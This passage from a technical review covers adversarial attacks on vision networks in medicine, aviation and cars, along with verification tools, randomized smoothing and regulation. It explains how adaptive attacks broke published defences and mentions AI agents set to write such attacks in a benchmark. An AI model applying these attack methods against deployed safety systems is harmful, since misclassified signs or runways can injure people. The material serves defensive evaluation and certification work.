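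- *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that robust chest X-ray networks also worked well on 22,433 images from another institution.
- Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, compared networks for classifying skin lesions and mapping the brain. Networks that did about equally well on new data differed widely under attack.

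The last result, the most relevant, is evidence against using robustness to attack as a substitute for testing at a new site. Adversarial training may not be a reliable remedy either, since Moayeri and colleagues found it can increase a network's reliance on spurious features. A better test would rank many medical networks by accuracy under attack and check whether that ranking predicts their ordinary accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data.

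### Landing by camera

Many airliners can land themselves. According to *LARD* (2023), which presents a dataset of runway images, automatic landing systems are expensive to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle, so pilots use them only in bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot must still see the runway at a set distance. A camera and a neural network could help guide the aircraft, including at small airports that lack the ground equipment.

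Researchers have published far fewer attacks on aircraft vision than on cars. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists adversarial robustness as one of three main challenges for runway detectors, along with the runway's changing size in the image and the computation required. Other researchers look for worst cases of any kind. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) defined requirements for a safe landing and checked them against real flight data. They then ran an automated search in a flight simulator for conditions in which a camera-guided Beechcraft Baron would violate those requirements. Such a search can find dangerous combinations of ordinary conditions, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

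Distance makes a physical attack difficult. With the camera used earlier for the road-sign example, a runway 45 metres wide spans only 12 pixels from 5 kilometres away. Each pixel covers 3.6 metres across the runway and about 70 metres along it, because an aircraft on the usual 3° approach sees the ground at a very shallow angle. A pattern on the ground would have to be very large to affect the network at that range, though a sharper camera would record smaller ones. Closer to the runway, smaller patterns become visible, but there is less time to correct an error. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second touches down about 16 seconds after passing a height of 60 metres.

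Regulators expect any failure that would crash a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests cannot establish this, since showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of independent parts. This calculation does not work for a neural network if nobody knows how often it fails, or if its backup fails on the same images.

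Deliberate attacks would use up the allowance even faster. Suppose an aircraft landed by camera alone, each flight lasted an hour, and 30% of attacks caused a crash. One attack in every 300 million landings would then reach the limit. At roughly 40 million airline flights a year, that is one attack worldwide every seven or eight years. The official limit covers failures, not sabotage, but the comparison shows why a fragile network could not land an airliner without an independent check.

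*LARD 2.0* (2026) describes two kinds of check that researchers are developing. Kouvaros and colleagues applied formal verification to networks that locate key points in an image to estimate the aircraft's position. This is harder than verifying collision-avoidance networks, which can work from a few numbers such as distance and heading. Valentin and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each position estimate and monitored the system during the landing, using a method adapted from satellite navigation that checks for measurements inconsistent with the rest. If a monitor detects a problem early enough, the aircraft can climb away and try again. An attack that hides the runway should then delay the landing and use extra fuel. An attack that makes the runway appear slightly to one side is more dangerous because the landing may continue.

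## Testing, proof and legal requirements

A manufacturer that wants to use a neural network where errors can kill people needs evidence that the network is safe enough. Testing the network with attacks can prove that it has a weakness, but finding none proves little, because a better attack might have worked. A mathematical proof rules out every attack, but only within a stated limit.

### How published defences failed

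An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an *adaptive attack* against it. Few researchers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had withstood adaptive attacks designed by their own inventors. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

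One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient gives PGD no useful direction. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can search for them using only the network's output scores. Other defences first clean the image with a step that has no gradient. The attacker can run that step as normal but leave it out when computing the gradient.

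The inventors often tested their defences inadequately because they reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. In some tests the attack maximized the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have missed the errors. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### What AutoAttack standardized

Croce and Hein (2020) automated as much of robustness testing as they could in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Ordinary PGD can fail even when a network is not robust. If the correct logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the other classes' probabilities are too small for 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is computed as exactly zero. Dividing all the logits by 10 makes the gradient usable again without changing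 the network's predictions. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest wrong one, then divides the result by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits multiplies both differences by the same factor, so the loss stays the same.

They also modified PGD to set its step size automatically. It starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget. When progress stalls, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.

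AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- the improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- the improved PGD on a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. The fixed settings make results from different papers comparable and prevent researchers from making their own defence look good by tuning the attack badly. However, a defence can be built, deliberately or not, to resist only these four attacks. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a RobustBench score should be read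 as the result of one.

Researchers still have to design the adaptive part by hand, though language models may soon do much of it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving AI agents a paper and its code and asking for working attacks. The best agent broke 75% of 24 defences that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises, but the best success rate on 51 implementations from real research code was 21%. Much stronger models have appeared since early 2025, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

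In the same project, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run, so they could not independently test the rest. Most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing instructions.

### Exact proofs for a collision-avoidance system

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers considered replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

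*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified these networks by turning each safety requirement into a search for an input that would violate it. If the search covers every case and finds none, the requirement holds. Once each ReLU's state (on or off) is fixed, the network is linear, and the standard simplex method can determine whether such an input exists. But 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most of them by leaving the states open, repairing inconsistencies as they arise, and splitting a ReLU into two cases only when repairs keep failing. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the states of the rest often followed.

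Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. While checking another requirement, they found an error, an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Some proofs took days, and some attempts never finished. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

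These proofs cover whole ranges of flight situations, which makes them much more useful than a proof about one photograph. They still assume that the sensor readings for distance and speed are correct. They also do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move.

### Bounds for larger networks

Exact search is too slow for large image networks, so most tools calculate bounds instead. They start with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, then work out the range for each neuron, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, the proof is complete.

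Simple ranges are too loose because they treat related values as independent. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a later neuron subtracts one copy of it from another, the result is always 0, but simple ranges give −0.2 to 0.2. This slack grows with every layer. A method called CROWN uses straight-line bounds expressed in terms of the input, so the copies cancel. For example, when a ReLU's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, its output is never above the line $\tfrac{3}{4}(z+1)$.

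If the bounds are still too loose, the software splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases and bounds each separately. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) made this combination up to a thousand times faster in *Beta-CROWN*, and the resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in 2025 in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification software. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give its results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

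| Task | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR10 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Road signs | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the photograph and transformer tasks and had removed easy cases, so those rows are not estimates of robust accuracy. The road-sign networks, which use simplified weights to save power, did worst. They classified up to 96% of ordinary German signs correctly, but at least seven of the nine test cases had a counterexample at the smallest of five perturbation budgets.

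Verification software can also be wrong. In one benchmark, all 50 cases had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had supplied the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools wrongly reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the cases. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but failed on another because of rounding. A proof that assumes ideal arithmetic therefore may not hold exactly for the chip in a car.

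Networks are easier to verify if developers train them for it, by minimizing the worst loss that the bounds allow, but this training lowers accuracy considerably. MTL-IBP, one of the methods that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares, reached a *certified accuracy* of about 35% on CIFAR10 at a budget of 8/255, with clean accuracy just above 50%. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier proves that the network's answer is correct and remains correct under any perturbation within the budget. The best adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 75% of images at that budget, but without a proof. For any one network, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is why *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both, using AutoAttack for the latter.

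### Randomized smoothing

For large networks, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used a different approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No L2 change shorter than the *certified radius* can then alter the answer:

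$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so

$$R = 0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16$$

In the proof, the classifier with these probabilities that is easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, the same half-space that appeared in the theorems about high-dimensional geometry. A change of length 1 would reduce its 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 would reduce it to 50%. Any other classifier with these probabilities does at least as well. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for any size or architecture.

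The radius is small in practical terms. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly alters each value by less than one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who concentrates the change could alter 100 values by about 30 levels each. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, because more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image.

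Researchers can't compute the probabilities exactly, so they estimate them from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical setting of 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the estimate only guarantees that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to $3.2\sigma$. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows the effect of such a limit on MNIST. With noise of 0.25, basic smoothing certified 69% of digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0.

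A car with a 20-frame-per-second camera would need 200,000 network passes a second to certify every frame this way. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers both this much computation and the chance of false certificates unacceptable for security-critical uses. It instead builds networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, and extends the method to billions of parameters. If such a network's outputs are never farther apart than the corresponding inputs, and its top logit leads the next by $m$, no L2 change shorter than $m/\sqrt{2}$ can alter the label. Computing this guarantee takes one pass and no sampling.

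### What a proof about pixels leaves out

A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half the full range has an L2 norm of about 17, fifteen times the radius in the example. A new viewpoint causes at least as large a change. If a sharp vertical edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel in a 224 × 224 image, the L2 norm of the change is about 26. Rain alters the whole image. The proof covers none of these changes, although they would hardly affect a person's ability to recognise what the image shows.

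Researchers can verify other kinds of change if they can describe them mathematically. One VNN-COMP task covers camera movement, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another task uses a generator to produce slanted digits, so the proof applies to real slanted digits only as far as the generator imitates them accurately.

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same when changes to the input are within the certified limit, but that answer can still be wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that exploits this. They made changes that exceeded the limit but were hard for people to see, chosen so that the altered image received its own certificate for the wrong class.

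### Rules for vehicles

Car safety standards divide accidents by cause, and adversarial examples don't fit neatly into one category. ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, covers hazards from malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. If a sticker causes a car to misread a road sign, there may be no malfunction in this sense, since every part works as designed. An attack also has no natural frequency for engineers to rate.

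ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, including glare, dirt and unusual objects. The standard therefore covers the fence slats that can cause errors in a stereo camera, but it excludes security threats, such as a person projecting stripes onto a truck to cause the same errors.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Developers have to derive requirements for the network and its data from the safety needs of the whole vehicle, and support these requirements with a reasoned argument. Robustness is one of the properties to consider, but the document doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

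UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks and is binding in the EU and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them and test the result. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors and false sensor readings, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list does not name adversarial examples, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so a well-known attack on sign readers should count. The regulation does not prescribe a test for such an attack.

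The UN rules on automated driving add little on this point. Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, which manufacturers show by complying with Regulation 155. UN negotiators have drawn up broader rules for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, tests and monitoring on the road. In practice, manufacturers largely decide through their own risk assessments how much to test a car against adversarial signs.

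### The EU AI Act, medicine and aviation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to such inputs. The article sets no numerical threshold, so what is appropriate will have to be decided through technical standards and individual assessments.

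Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not currently apply directly to cars. Under Article 2 of the Act as adopted in 2024, vehicles and aircraft that need type approval or certification under their own EU laws are exempt from most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, so Article 15 can still influence future rules for cars.

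The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies Article 15 directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. In the United States, makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, another name for adversarial examples, among the threats to address.

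Aviation regulators are still working out what to require. Every line of conventional aircraft software must trace to a written requirement, which is impossible for a network's weights. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency instead proposes evidence about the training data, the conditions of use, and the network's stability under small input changes. Proofs could supply part of that evidence. In VNN-COMP, six of the seven tools proved or disproved the required property in all 62 cases for Collins Aerospace networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out.

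NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives regulators a common vocabulary but imposes no duties. It describes adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defences against evasion that have held up best, though each has limits.

### What a safety case can argue

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a neural network, this means showing that the remaining errors are unlikely to hurt anyone, which does not require the network to be robust to every adversarial example.

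For example, the operator of a driverless shuttle that must stop at every stop sign on a fixed route can limit it to 25 mph in good weather. Gentle braking then takes about 18 metres, a distance at which sign detectors work well. A map can list every permanent sign, so that if the camera misses one, monitoring software detects the disagreement and the shuttle still slows down. Lidar can confirm that a post stands where the map shows it, though a second sensor adds less protection if one attack can fool both. If disagreements recur at the same corner, the operator would send someone to inspect it.

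Each measure needs its own evidence. The operator has to show that the map is up to date and that an attacker cannot easily change it. A temporary sign at roadworks is not on the map, so the shuttle must detect it by camera or avoid the roadworks. The fallback also has to be safe, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, and an attacker who learns what triggers a stop could block a road.

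The case can then claim that the shuttle will still stop at permanent signs if attackers alter what the camera sees, as long as they cannot alter the map. Tests and proofs can support that claim, but they cannot show how many people will attack the shuttle, how much those people will know about its software or how hard they will try. The operator has to state assumptions about these things and decide in advance what would overturn them. If someone publishes an attack that works on the shuttle's detector, for instance, the operator might restrict the route or suspend the service until engineers have tested a fix.
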